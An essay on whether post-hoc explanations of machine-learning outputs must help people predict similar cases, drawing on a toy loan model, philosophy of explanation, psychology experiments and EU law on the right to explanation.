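# What makes a post-hoc explanation of a learned model's output useful

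## What a post-hoc explanation is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a learned model produced a particular output, given after the output and without changing the model. A bank may give one to a customer whose loan application its software has rejected, and a language model can generate one for an answer it has just produced. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points to Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation, although scholars still debate how to interpret it. Researchers disagree about what makes a post-hoc explanation useful, and particularly about whether it must help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

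A learned model is a function that a training algorithm has fitted to examples. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual setting. The input x is a row of facts about a person, such as age and income, and often has dozens or hundreds of entries. The algorithm learns a decision function f from many past rows with known results. The output f(x) may be a yes or no, or a risk score that someone uses to make a decision.

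Some learned models are simple enough to read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed a strict test for this: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies nearly the same test ten years later, and limits the depth of its decision trees to meet it. Size matters more here than the type of model. Lipton argued that a linear model with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. (He called this kind of readability "simulatability". Researchers who test explanations now mostly use the word for how well a person or another model can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations.)

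When nobody can read a model in this way, the remaining option is to explain its outputs afterwards. Lipton compared this with how people explain their own decisions, since they may decide by one process and explain the decision by another. With post-hoc explanations, the developer does not have to give up accuracy for a simpler model and, as Bordt and colleagues point out, does not have to disclose the model either. But the explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it.

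### A loan model small enough to check

An invented bank uses a model that approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 40,000 and the debt ratio is at most 0.4, or if savings are at least 50,000. Write I = 1 when the income condition holds and I = 0 when it does not, and do the same with D for the debt ratio and S for savings. Then

f = (I and D) or S.

Three yes/no conditions give eight possible inputs:

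| I (income) | D (debt ratio) | S (savings) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse (the applicant) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse (a second applicant) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

A real lending model would be far larger, and its rule would not be visible. In this example, the reader can see the rule and check an explanation against it, but the people who receive the explanations see only the model's outputs.

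The applicant has an income of 38,000, a debt ratio of 0.30 and savings of 5,000, so I = 0, D = 1 and S = 0. The model's output is a refusal, and the bank's explanation is "your income was too low". This is true, because raising the income to 40,000 and changing nothing else would turn the output into an approval. Savings of 50,000 would have had the same effect, so the bank could also have truthfully said that the applicant's savings were too low. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated learned function generally has no single true internal reason for a decision, and even this function of three conditions has two candidates.

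Suppose a second applicant has an income of 45,000, a debt ratio of 0.45 and savings of 5,000. Someone who has heard only the first explanation will probably predict an approval, because this income is above the threshold. The model refuses this applicant too, because the debt ratio is too high and the savings are too small. The explanation was accurate about the first applicant, but it left out a condition that the first applicant happened to meet.

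A count shows how much the explanation left open. Günther and colleagues treat an explanation as a way of ruling out candidate functions, beyond those that the output has already ruled out. With eight inputs and two possible outputs for each, there are 2⁸ = 256 candidate models. The applicant's refusal removes half of them and leaves 128. "Your income was too low", read strictly as a claim that this applicant would have got the loan with a sufficient income, fixes one more output and leaves 64. Of those 64, exactly 32 approve the second applicant and 32 refuse. It does not help to assume that more income, less debt and more savings can never hurt: the rule "approve whenever income is at least 40,000" satisfies that assumption and fits everything the applicant has learned, and so does the bank's actual rule. The wrong prediction therefore comes from the step that the listener adds. (Günther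 and colleagues set a higher bar than counting. They call an explanation informative only if the remaining functions are also less complex as a set, which they measure by how well such a set can fit random labels.)

The same gap occurs with language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes participants who read a model's explanation of one answer and then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In some cases the explanation did not address the condition the follow-up changed, and the participants had no stable rule for making their prediction.

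### Scope and faithfulness

"Your income was too low" is a local explanation because it accounts for one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all its inputs, which for the loan model means stating the whole rule. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) illustrates the difference with decision trees. A person can understand a small tree as a whole, so the tree itself is a global explanation of its predictions. A large tree of modest depth may be too big to understand as a whole, but the path from its root to one leaf still explains the predictions for the cases that end there.

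Post-hoc explanations are usually local because, as Bordt and colleagues put it, there is no general way to summarise everything a black-box model does. How far a local explanation reaches is often unclear. Lipton warned that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, may look very different after a single pixel changes. Dasgupta and colleagues found that feature-importance explanations sometimes don't specify their scope, so nobody can tell whether they apply to another case. As one remedy, Günther and colleagues consider attaching a region in which the explanation is guaranteed to hold. The bank could have written, "Your income was too low; for anyone with a debt ratio of at most 0.4 and savings below 50,000, income decides." That explanation gives correct predictions throughout its region, which does not include the second applicant.

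Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the output. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Hase and Shen, who summarised 70 papers on interpretability, note that many researchers score explanations by how closely they resemble human ones. They say this measures plausibility and may reward deceptive methods.

Measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. One of the two that Dasgupta and colleagues propose is sufficiency, the proportion of other cases with the cited property that receive the same output from the model. For the loan applicant, the property is an income below 40,000. Suppose that one in twenty people with such incomes has savings of 50,000 or more, and that the model approves those people and refuses the rest. The sufficiency of "your income was too low" is then 0.95. Sufficiency depends on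 who applies, so it would fall if the bank opened a branch among retired people with small incomes and large savings. But the calculation excludes the second applicant, whose income is above 40,000.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to related inputs. On this approach, the second applicant may well count. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's decision process, from whether the explanation is useful to anyone. Whether calling an explanation faithful implies that it should help people predict new cases may thus depend on who is using the term.

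### What counts as a similar case

A counterfactual input is a changed version of the explained input, which one runs through the model to see what it would have done. A similar case is an input close enough to the explained one that the explanation should apply to it, and anyone who makes a claim about similar cases has to state how close that is. Mayne and colleagues allow two inputs to differ on at most two features. The second applicant counts as a similar case under this limit, since only income and debt ratio have changed. Under a limit of one feature, the second applicant would not count, and the bank's explanation would look better than it does now.

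Mayne and colleagues do not set the limit at one, because changing a single feature at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how features combine, which is where the bank's explanation fails. They also draw their cases from real data, because artificial edits such as random word insertions tend to produce irrelevant or incoherent inputs. Cases that differ too much from the original raise another problem, which they illustrate with an example from earlier work. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer must know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which no explanation of the hummingbird answer could provide.

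The choice of neighbourhood changes the score even in the loan model. A listener might turn "your income was too low" into the rule "approve if income is at least 40,000, otherwise refuse". This rule is right about two of the three inputs that differ from the applicant's in one condition, and three of the six that differ in one or two conditions. Someone with no explanation who always expects another refusal is right about one of the three and two of the six. So the explanation helps on average in both neighbourhoods, but it still misleads the listener about the second applicant, whose refusal the uninformed guesser would have predicted.

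### Three things an explanation may tell us

An explanation can tell us what would have changed a model's output. Hase and Shen, summarising a survey of the social sciences, report that most authors in the area think every why-question involves a contrast. For example, a loan applicant may ask why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it as expected. The answer names a difference between the two cases, such as a sufficient income. Bordt and colleagues contrast the wording "The low income of Mr. Smith was relevant for the refusal of the loan" with a statement that he would have received the loan had his income been 10,000 euros higher. The second wording commits the bank to a definite output for a definite input, which anyone with access to the model can check.

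An explanation can also help us predict what the model will do in similar cases. This is more demanding than predicting the result for one altered version of the applicant, because the claim must hold for a range of inputs. But someone can make such predictions without knowing what would change a particular decision. A clerk who has watched the bank refuse most people with small savings can predict its decisions fairly well and may have no idea what would have turned any one refusal into an approval.

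Another question is what someone should do now. The applicant may want recourse, a change that would bring a different decision next time. Earning 2,000 more or saving another 45,000 would be enough, but which is feasible depends on the applicant's life, not on the model. An applicant who finds a better-paid job but also borrows enough to push the debt ratio to 0.45 will be refused again. The right step may instead be for the applicant to contest the decision as unfair, or for the bank to repair the model. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation only by how much it improves somebody's decision. They list the ability to predict a model's output among the proxies that researchers measure when they have not asked what the explanation is for.

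### The predictive requirement in two strengths

According to the weak version of the predictive requirement, one way an explanation can be useful is by helping people predict the model's outputs in similar cases. An explanation that doesn't do this has a shortcoming but may still be useful for something else. According to the strong version, this is the only way an explanation can be useful, so even a true explanation of a past output is useless if it doesn't help people predict outputs in similar cases.

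Poché and colleagues give a current statement of the strong version when they write that an explanation is useful "insofar as" it enables someone to predict the model on inputs held back for the test. They take this principle from earlier work as the basis for an evaluation method, and because their paper is about flaws in that method, it argues little for the principle itself. *From Explainable to Explained AI*, by Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), goes further and defines an explanation as an ordinary-language hypothesis about what the model does, which must predict the model's output over a stated range of cases. The paper imagines a classifier that learned to tell cows from camels using pictures of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. The classifier does well on similar pictures but fails on new ones. "It is really a meadow-and-desert detector" counts as an explanation because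 one can test it with a picture of a cow on sand. The paper calls a heat map over the image a measurement, not an explanation.

Older work supports the weak version. Lipton found that researchers wanted interpretability so that they could trust a model, look for causes in the data, inform a human decision-maker or check for discrimination, and he saw no single notion behind these aims. The chapter *Interpretability* in Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning gives two definitions, the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result, without choosing between them. The refused applicant partly understands the cause of the decision but, as the second applicant showed, cannot predict the model's result consistently enough.

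It is also possible to predict a model's behavior without explaining it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to read one answer from a reasoning model, along with the reasoning that led to it, and estimate how likely the reasoning model is to repeat that answer. If explanations were useful only for prediction, a sufficiently accurate forecaster of this kind would make them mostly unnecessary, except where people have to make the predictions themselves.

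## The argument that an explanation must support prediction

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. Most philosophers of science had given up that view by the late 1960s, but a weaker version of it is the best argument for requiring that an explanation of a learned model's output support prediction.

### Explanation as derivation

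*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the larger space. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This account combines particular facts (the tube is glass, it contains mercury, the water is hot) with general laws about how the two materials expand and conduct heat. Together, the facts and laws entail that the column will fall and then rise.

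The general pattern is a deduction. If C₁, …, Cₖ are statements of particular conditions, L₁, …, Lᵣ are general laws and E describes the event, then an explanation of E has the form

C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ ⊢ E

where the symbol ⊢ means that E follows logically from what stands before it. The premises must include general laws that the deduction actually needs. They must also be true, and it must be possible, at least in principle, to test them by experiment or observation.

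A deduction that follows this pattern explains an event if someone carries it out afterwards, and would have predicted the event if they had done so beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, considered in time, could have served to predict the event. This became known as the symmetry thesis. They also thought explanation was important because of its "potential predictive force", which lets people anticipate events and sometimes control them.

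Many everyday explanations fall short of this standard. One of their examples is a car that overturned "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone, since the explanation states no law and too few of the conditions. "Your income was too low" is incomplete in the same way. For the refusal to follow, the bank would have to add that the applicant's savings were below 50,000 and that the model refuses everyone with an income below 40,000 and savings below 50,000.

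But even the completed explanation doesn't help predict the model's output for the second applicant, whose income is above 40,000. Its law covers only two of the eight possible inputs: the first applicant's and the one that differs from it in the debt ratio. The symmetry thesis concerns the event being explained. How much an explanation implies about other cases depends on how general its law is, and Hempel and Oppenheim set no minimum for that generality.

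### Predictions that do not explain, and explanations that do not predict

The symmetry thesis is that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every prediction, at least where no statistics are involved, could serve as an explanation. *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of Salmon's history of the subject, treats these two claims separately.

The claim that every prediction explains is the easier one to refute. If a storm always follows a sharp drop in a barometer's reading, the drop predicts the storm but does not explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Long before Newton, mariners could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why the method worked. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (Douglas, 2009) reports that Scheffler made the general point in 1957 that people can predict successfully without an adequate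 explanation. He also noted that an acceptable explanation, unlike a prediction, has to be true.

In another of Salmon's examples, someone casts a "dissolving spell" on table salt, which then dissolves in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so we can correctly deduce that this salt will dissolve, although the spell has no effect. The bank could make the same mistake by writing, "We refused you because your debt ratio was at most 0.4, your income was below 40,000 and your savings were below 50,000." The model refuses everyone who fits that description, but the acceptable debt ratio played no part in the refusal.

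The claim that matters more for the predictive requirement is that every explanation could have predicted its event. Douglas recounts three objections to it. Rescher doubted in 1958 that laws of the required kind govern our universe. In 1959, Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events even though the theory rules out predicting them. Scriven argued the same year that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without predicting what will evolve.

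Scriven's best-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis. It occurs only in people whose syphilis went untreated, so untreated syphilis explains why a patient has it. But only about a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the best prediction beforehand would have been that the patient would not develop it.

Salmon thought this objection applied to fewer explanations than its author supposed. The 1948 paper dealt only with explanations that use exceptionless laws. The claim that an explanation could have predicted its event is safe for these, because it amounts to saying that a conclusion follows from its premises. Paresis and evolution count against the claim only when it is extended to statistical explanations, as Hempel later did. Salmon found the paresis case "quite telling" against that extended claim. Angel (1967) still defended the thesis in *Explanation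 and Prediction*, calling the reaction against it a retrograde movement and a symptom of irrationalism, but most philosophers had abandoned the thesis by then.

The explanation in the paresis case still supports good predictions about other people, even though no one could have used it to predict the illness it explains. Someone who accepts it can predict that people who have never had syphilis will not develop paresis, and that about one in four of those with latent untreated syphilis will.

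### New predictions as a test

By 1965 Hempel had dropped the passage about predictive force from the reprint of the 1948 paper. He was still interested in prediction, and his essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, from the same year, begins by naming foresight and control as one of the two main motives for science. But philosophers then developed theories of explanation with little reference to prediction. Douglas argues that they went too far, though she would not bring back the symmetry thesis. In her view, an explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but it must help people make new predictions, which then test the explanation.

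Douglas starts by asking why anyone should want explanations. In a 1978 address, Salmon imagined a version of Laplace's demon that could work out every past and future event. He argued that even with such powers we would still want explanations, because they tell us about the mechanisms behind what we observe. But eleven years later he wrote that the demon would have no occasion to ask "Why?" Douglas also doubts that explanations would add anything except psychological satisfaction for someone who can already predict everything.

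Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. Trout, whom she cites, argued in 2002 that a sense of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight. Once people know the outcome, they settle on a story about how it came about, even if they would never have thought of it beforehand.

Douglas argues that explanations are valuable because people are imperfect predictors. The world is too complex for us to handle as a collection of separate facts. An explanation organises some of them so that we can work out what should happen in a situation we have not yet examined, and then check. If low pressure causes rain, for example, there should be rain where the pressure is low. When we check, we soon find that temperature and moisture matter too, and we correct the explanation. Reasoning by analogy, or imagining how a mechanism would work in a slightly different setting,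 may be enough to get from an explanation to a prediction without a strict deduction.

This requirement is easier to meet than it may sound, because Douglas counts as a prediction any claim about something the predictor does not yet know, even if it happened long ago. Evolutionary theory therefore makes predictions, such as that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of Tyrannosaurus rex. Explanations of one-time events can also qualify. For example, accounts of the Big Bang have implications for the background radiation that astronomers can measure.

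A "just-so" story does not meet the requirement. Kipling's tales give causal accounts of how the leopard got its spots and the elephant its trunk, but nobody can tell from them whether other animals should acquire spots, and any prediction drawn from them soon fails. Vague explanations have a milder form of the same fault. Douglas's example is explaining a rise in global temperature by saying that something in the planet's conditions is changing, which is very likely true but gives scientists almost nothing to test. An explanation in terms of greenhouse gases is more likely to be wrong because it is more specific, but they can test it in many ways.

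She follows the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) on why new predictions should count for more than a good fit with existing evidence. A scientist who already has the evidence can fudge a theory until it fits, and a successful prediction gives some assurance that this has not happened.

Douglas's conclusion is narrower than the strong version of the predictive requirement. She limits it to scientific explanation, although she suspects that the same qualities are virtues elsewhere. She calls an explanation that generates no predictions scientifically suspect, but does not call it useless. The new predictions she has in mind may concern anything the explanation bears on, even if it doesn't resemble the original case.

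### What people accept as an explanation

Psychologists have reached a related idea by asking which explanations people accept. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) studied explanations that cite a function, such as "we have hearts because they pump blood".

In their first experiment, 36 Harvard undergraduates read short stories in which an object acquires a useful property. In one story, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves and prefer the large ones because they produce echoes. In the "design" version, she enlarges all the caves to get louder echoes. In the "popularity" version, she doesn't know about the echoes but enlarges the other caves because she notices that visitors prefer large ones. In the "accident" version, she enlarges the caves by mistake while making them safer. Participants then judged whether "because larger caves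 produce audible echoes" was an acceptable answer to why the caves are large. Across all the stories, they accepted such answers 86 per cent of the time for design, 50 per cent for popularity and 17 per cent for accidents.

The 50 per cent is puzzling, because the echoes also caused the enlargement in the popularity version, through the visitors' preferences. Some participants may have missed this. In a second experiment, Lombrozo and Carey asked 32 students whether the change would still have happened if the property had not been useful. The students recognised the causal role of the function 81 per cent of the time but accepted the explanation only 53 per cent, so many of them evidently wanted more from an explanation than a cause.

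Participants might have accepted functional explanations only when they saw an intention behind the function. A third experiment, with 36 students, made that unlikely. It used stories about animals, such as a lemur with large eyes that are good for catching bugs. When natural selection had produced the trait, 94 per cent accepted the functional explanation, compared with 78 per cent when people had bred the animals for it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Natural selection involves no intention, but it follows a familiar general pattern.

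The fourth experiment, with 72 people, tested the effect of such a pattern directly. Participants accepted the functional explanation 58 per cent of the time after reading a single popularity story, and 81 per cent of the time if they had first read two similar stories about the same person. Repeating accident stories had no such effect, so mentioning functions more often was not enough to raise acceptance. In a fifth experiment, participants who accepted the explanation also found another story of the same kind more plausible (6.23 against 5.50 on a seven-point scale), though this difference was significant only on a one-tailed test.

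Lombrozo and Carey proposed that explanations serve to supply information people can probably use to predict and intervene in new cases, a hypothesis they called "explanation for export". This would explain why people blame a forest fire on an unattended campfire and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Oxygen is nearly always present, so it rarely makes a difference from one case to the next, as a campfire does.

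Explaining may also help people find patterns that they can apply to new cases. *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (Lombrozo, 2011) describes an experiment in which people studied two kinds of alien robot. An obvious rule sorted 75 per cent of the robots correctly, and a subtler rule sorted all of them. Participants who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind discovered the subtler rule more often than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied freely. But when no rule fitted every case, asking people to explain could slow their learning.

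None of this shows what an explanation ought to do. Lombrozo and Carey note that the philosophical accounts they discuss are normative, whereas they ask what people in fact accept. Aristotle accepted that rocks fall in order to reach their natural place, but that did not make it a good explanation. Even if explanation usually serves prediction, it may also serve other purposes. The experiments are also limited as evidence about prediction, because the participants were mostly Harvard students, the explanations were all of one type, and nobody checked whether the explanations people accepted would have helped them predict better.

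The findings are still useful to anyone who writes explanations for other people. They suggest why someone would apply "your income was too low" to the second applicant, whether or not the bank meant it that way. The participants also responded to how general a process seemed. An explanation that resembles a familiar pattern might therefore satisfy people even when the model does not follow that pattern, although stories about caves and gophers are only suggestive evidence of this.

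### Rerunning the model

Biologists and historians cannot rerun past events, such as the evolution of the leopard's spots, so they have to look for traces of what happened. Anyone with a copy of a learned model can run it on a counterfactual input, which tests a claim about what the output depended on more directly than most historical explanations can be tested.

The bank can check "your income was too low" by running the same application with an income of 40,000, and a refusal would prove the explanation wrong. A letter that attributes the refusal to "your overall financial profile" implies, read strictly, only that some change in the three conditions would have led to an approval. That excludes only a model that refuses everyone, leaving 127 of the 128 candidate functions that fit the refusal, whereas "your income was too low" leaves 64. Because the vague letter excludes so little, it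 is almost impossible to refute and almost worthless as a guide.

Rerunning the model also handles the counterexamples to the symmetry thesis. To test whether the debt ratio contributed to the first applicant's refusal, the bank can raise it to 0.45 and keep income and savings the same. The model still refuses, so the acceptable debt ratio was as irrelevant as the spell on the salt. Or suppose that the application form records the applicant's district, that the model ignores it, and that most people in one district have low incomes and small savings. The district would then predict refusals as the barometer predicts storms, but changing it on the form and rerunning the model would show that it has no effect on the decision.

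The test can wrongly suggest that no condition mattered if it changes only one at a time. An applicant who meets all three conditions gets the loan, and would still get it if any one of them failed. The model refuses only when the savings condition fails along with the income or debt condition.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in a quarter of runs when the question contains a misleading hint, and never does so without the hint. The hint explains a wrong answer much as untreated syphilis explains paresis, even though the best prediction for any single run was a correct answer. Checking the explanation requires comparing how often the model answers wrongly over many runs with and without the hint.

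Rerunning a model protects against hindsight only if someone commits to a prediction first. An analyst who has seen fifty of a bank's decisions can usually find some rule that fits them all. If the analyst writes down the expected outputs for ten new applications before running the model on them, the analyst can't adjust the rule afterwards to fit the results.

This method cannot test some claims. One program might check the applicant's savings first and approve at once if they are sufficient, while another looks up the answer in the table of eight rows. Both give the same output for every input, so no change to an application could reveal which one the bank had used. To test a claim about the inner workings, someone has to alter part of the program. The claim predicts what happens when that part changes, but it doesn't help anyone predict the result for a similar applicant.

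### From "some prediction" to "only prediction"

Part of the argument for the predictive requirement is sound. Someone who explains an output causally claims that it depended on something, and so would, or at least might, have been different if that thing had been different. If the explanation implies nothing beyond the output already observed, no further observation can count against it, and nobody can distinguish it from a story invented to fit that output. A causal explanation therefore has to support some prediction beyond its own case if anyone is to check it. For learned models, there is often little excuse for not checking.

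The strong version of the requirement demands much more. "Your income was too low" passes its test but still misleads people about the second applicant, so an explanation can be checkable and correct without helping much in similar cases. The person who checks an explanation may also not be the person who receives it. An auditor can rerun the model, and the applicant can then rely on the verified explanation, perhaps to contest the decision, without predicting anything. Passing a test is a condition for trusting an explanation, but it doesn't determine what people may then use the explanation for.

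Some philosophers would reject "only" for the simpler reason that they value understanding for its own sake. Lombrozo quotes Michael Strevens to this effect, and Hempel, who named intellectual curiosity alongside prediction and control as a motive for science. She thinks explanations have practical value even when they feel like ends in themselves. Trout's warning also applies here, because feeling that one understands something is weak evidence that one does. But the warning is about unchecked explanations, and is no reason to call curiosity worthless once an explanation has passed its test.

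The perfect predictor raises a further difficulty for the strong version. The bank is close to being Laplace's demon with respect to its own model, because it can find the output for any application by running the model. If explanations were useful only for predicting outputs, the bank would have little reason to ask why its model had refused anyone. Douglas's account suggests the reply that the bank cannot run every possible application, and an explanation helps it decide which ones to try. That is a good reply for a model with dozens of inputs, but it is less convincing for the loan model, whose eight outputs fit on a single page. The applicant with that page could still want to be told which of the circumstances led to the refusal, without wanting to predict what the model would do for anyone else.

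## What an explanation can be good for without predicting similar cases

The invented bank's previous loan model was the same as its present one, except that it required an income of at least 45,000 from women and 40,000 from men. Maria applied with an income of 42,000, a debt ratio of 0.30 and savings of 5,000. The model rejected her application, and the bank retired it a week later. An explanation of Maria's refusal cannot help anyone predict the model's future decisions, because it will make none, but it still matters whether the bank refused her because she is a woman.

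Anyone with a copy of the retired model can check whether Maria was refused because of her sex by running her application again with "male" in place of "female". The output changes to an approval. Elena applied in the same week with an income of 38,000 and the same debt ratio and savings, but the model would also have refused a man with her finances. The bank applied a stricter rule to both women than to men, but only Maria lost a loan because of it.

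Under the strong version of the predictive requirement, these findings are useless because the retired model has no future cases. A defender could reply that Maria's application with one entry changed is a similar case, and that the explanation predicts the output for it. It does count as similar by the standard of Mayne and colleagues, who allow up to two changed features. But nobody needs to predict that output, since a court can get it by running the model. The output is important because of what it shows about a decision the bank has already made.

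### Contesting, responsibility and compensation

Maria needs grounds to contest the refusal. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell set three aims for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to someone's data that would have led to a different decision. Two of the aims concern only the decision already made: helping people understand why they received it and giving them grounds to contest it. The third is to show people what they would have to change to get a better result in future.

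The participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), an interview study that included people from the United States and Finland, described an explanation as the foundation of an appeal. They also thought it would help them find mistakes, such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score. If a bank had recorded savings of 5,000 for someone who has 55,000, the explanation "your savings were too low" would let that person spot the error without understanding anything else about the model. One participant said an explanation might also show people that they had no reason to appeal. These are opinions about what explanations would do, not evidence that people who receive them win more appeals.

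Assigning responsibility takes more than an explanation of the output. Rerunning Maria's application shows that the refusal depended on her sex, but not how the higher threshold got into the model. An employee may have entered it, or the training algorithm may have derived it from years of decisions by loan officers who were stricter with women. The bank may be answerable either way, but it can blame the employee only if the employee entered the threshold. An investigator would check the records of how the bank built the model, and finding the answer there would not improve anyone's predictions of the model's outputs.

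Compensation depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the bank had applied the men's threshold to everyone, Maria would have got her loan. If she then borrowed 10,000 elsewhere at 9 per cent instead of the bank's 6 per cent, the refusal cost her about 300 in the first year. Elena has no such loss to claim, though she may still have a complaint about unequal treatment. But the bank could also have treated everyone equally by raising the men's threshold to 45,000, and then it would still have refused Maria. Running the old model cannot show which rule the bank would have chosen.

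In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a more general argument for why people like Maria are owed an explanation. She bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. People who know an institution's rules can plan around them, but they can also look back at a decision, notice a mistake or an unfair rule, and hold someone to account for it. Vredenburgh argues that people need causal explanations, which describe how the rules led to a decision, and normative ones, which give the reasons for having those rules.

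Normative explanations fit the predictive requirement badly. Once Maria knows that the threshold for women was 45,000, learning why the bank chose it doesn't help her predict the model, but she needs to know the bank's reason to argue that it was a bad one. Explanation methods don't supply such reasons, since they describe how an output depends on the input, not whether it should. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) similarly argues that methods aimed at end users struggle to produce what lawyers would normally count as an explanation.

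In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Seth Lazar argues that those who exercise power owe explanations primarily to the political community that authorises it, so that people can judge whether the power is legitimate and rests on proper authority. He therefore focuses on whole decision systems rather than individual decisions. An explanation of a whole system will usually help people predict its decisions too, but on Lazar's account this is a by-product. A community could conclude from the explanation that the bank had no right to use the old model, and have no further interest in the model's outputs.

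In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that a right to an explanation does much for the people who hold it. They note that it leaves individuals to challenge bad decisions, and that individuals have rarely used their existing rights to see the data companies hold about them. Those who use these rights effectively are mainly journalists and insiders. A remedy will also often come too late for the person who asked.

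They add that most biased algorithms are biased inadvertently, without an explicit rule. Suppose the old model had no entry for sex but counted part-time work against applicants, and more women than men worked part-time. Nobody could test Maria's suspicion by changing "female" to "male". An investigator would have to compare the model's decisions about many men and women. Those decisions concern similar cases, but the bank already has them in its archive, so nobody has to predict them.

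### Recourse is a prediction about the same person

Recourse concerns the applicant's next application. The first applicant, whom the current model refused, knows that an income of 40,000 would have changed the output for the application already made. To act on this, the applicant has to assume that an income of 40,000 will still be enough in a year's time, after finding a better-paid job.

The bank may have changed its model by the time the applicant reapplies. Wachter and colleagues tie their third aim to the current decision-making model, and a new model might require an income of 42,000. The applicant may also have taken on more debt, and the explanation "your income was too low" doesn't mention that debt matters. For recourse, the bank should have written, "Raise your income to 40,000 and keep your debt ratio at or below 0.4."

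So for recourse, an explanation must correctly predict how the model treats similar cases, but only those whose circumstances the applicant could reach.

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that post-hoc explanations often fail at this task. Nicholson Price's 2025 review of their article in Jotwell gives the example of a prisoner who is denied parole and hears a plausible reason that may not be the real one, so the prisoner cannot tell what to do differently before the next hearing. Price also mentions a suggested alternative, letting people try many possible changes on a system and see what happens. They would then get predictions from the model without relying on an explanation.

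The retired model offers no recourse. An accurate explanation of its decision could even harm Maria if she waited to reapply until she earned 45,000, because the present model would approve her at her current 42,000. A bank can protect applicants from such changes by promising to honour its explanation for a year, even if it changes models. The applicant then relies on the bank's promise as well as on a description of the model.

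### What the law asks for

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that scholars argued for years over whether this and related provisions created a right to an explanation. One objection was that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, which is not binding.

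The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that there is such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more.

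The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. It said the main purpose of this information is to enable people to use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. The wider right of access also supports claims for correction of the data and for compensation. All of these concern a decision already made, and the Court did not require the explanation to help CK predict her next score or anyone else's, though she could presumably learn something about both from an account of the "principles" applied.

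An expert appointed by an Austrian court had proposed disclosing much more. The company would have had to give CK the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. So that she could check these, it would also have had to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. A mathematician with enough time could have used this material to predict nearly any score. The Court nevertheless held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough by itself, since it would be neither concise nor intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

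This doesn't refute the predictive requirement itself. Its defenders care about what a person can predict with an explanation, and most people could predict very little with a complex formula. But the Court wanted an intelligible explanation because CK had to be able to challenge the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by certain decisions in which the decision-maker relied on the output of a high-risk AI system. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists assessing loan applications among the high-risk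 uses.
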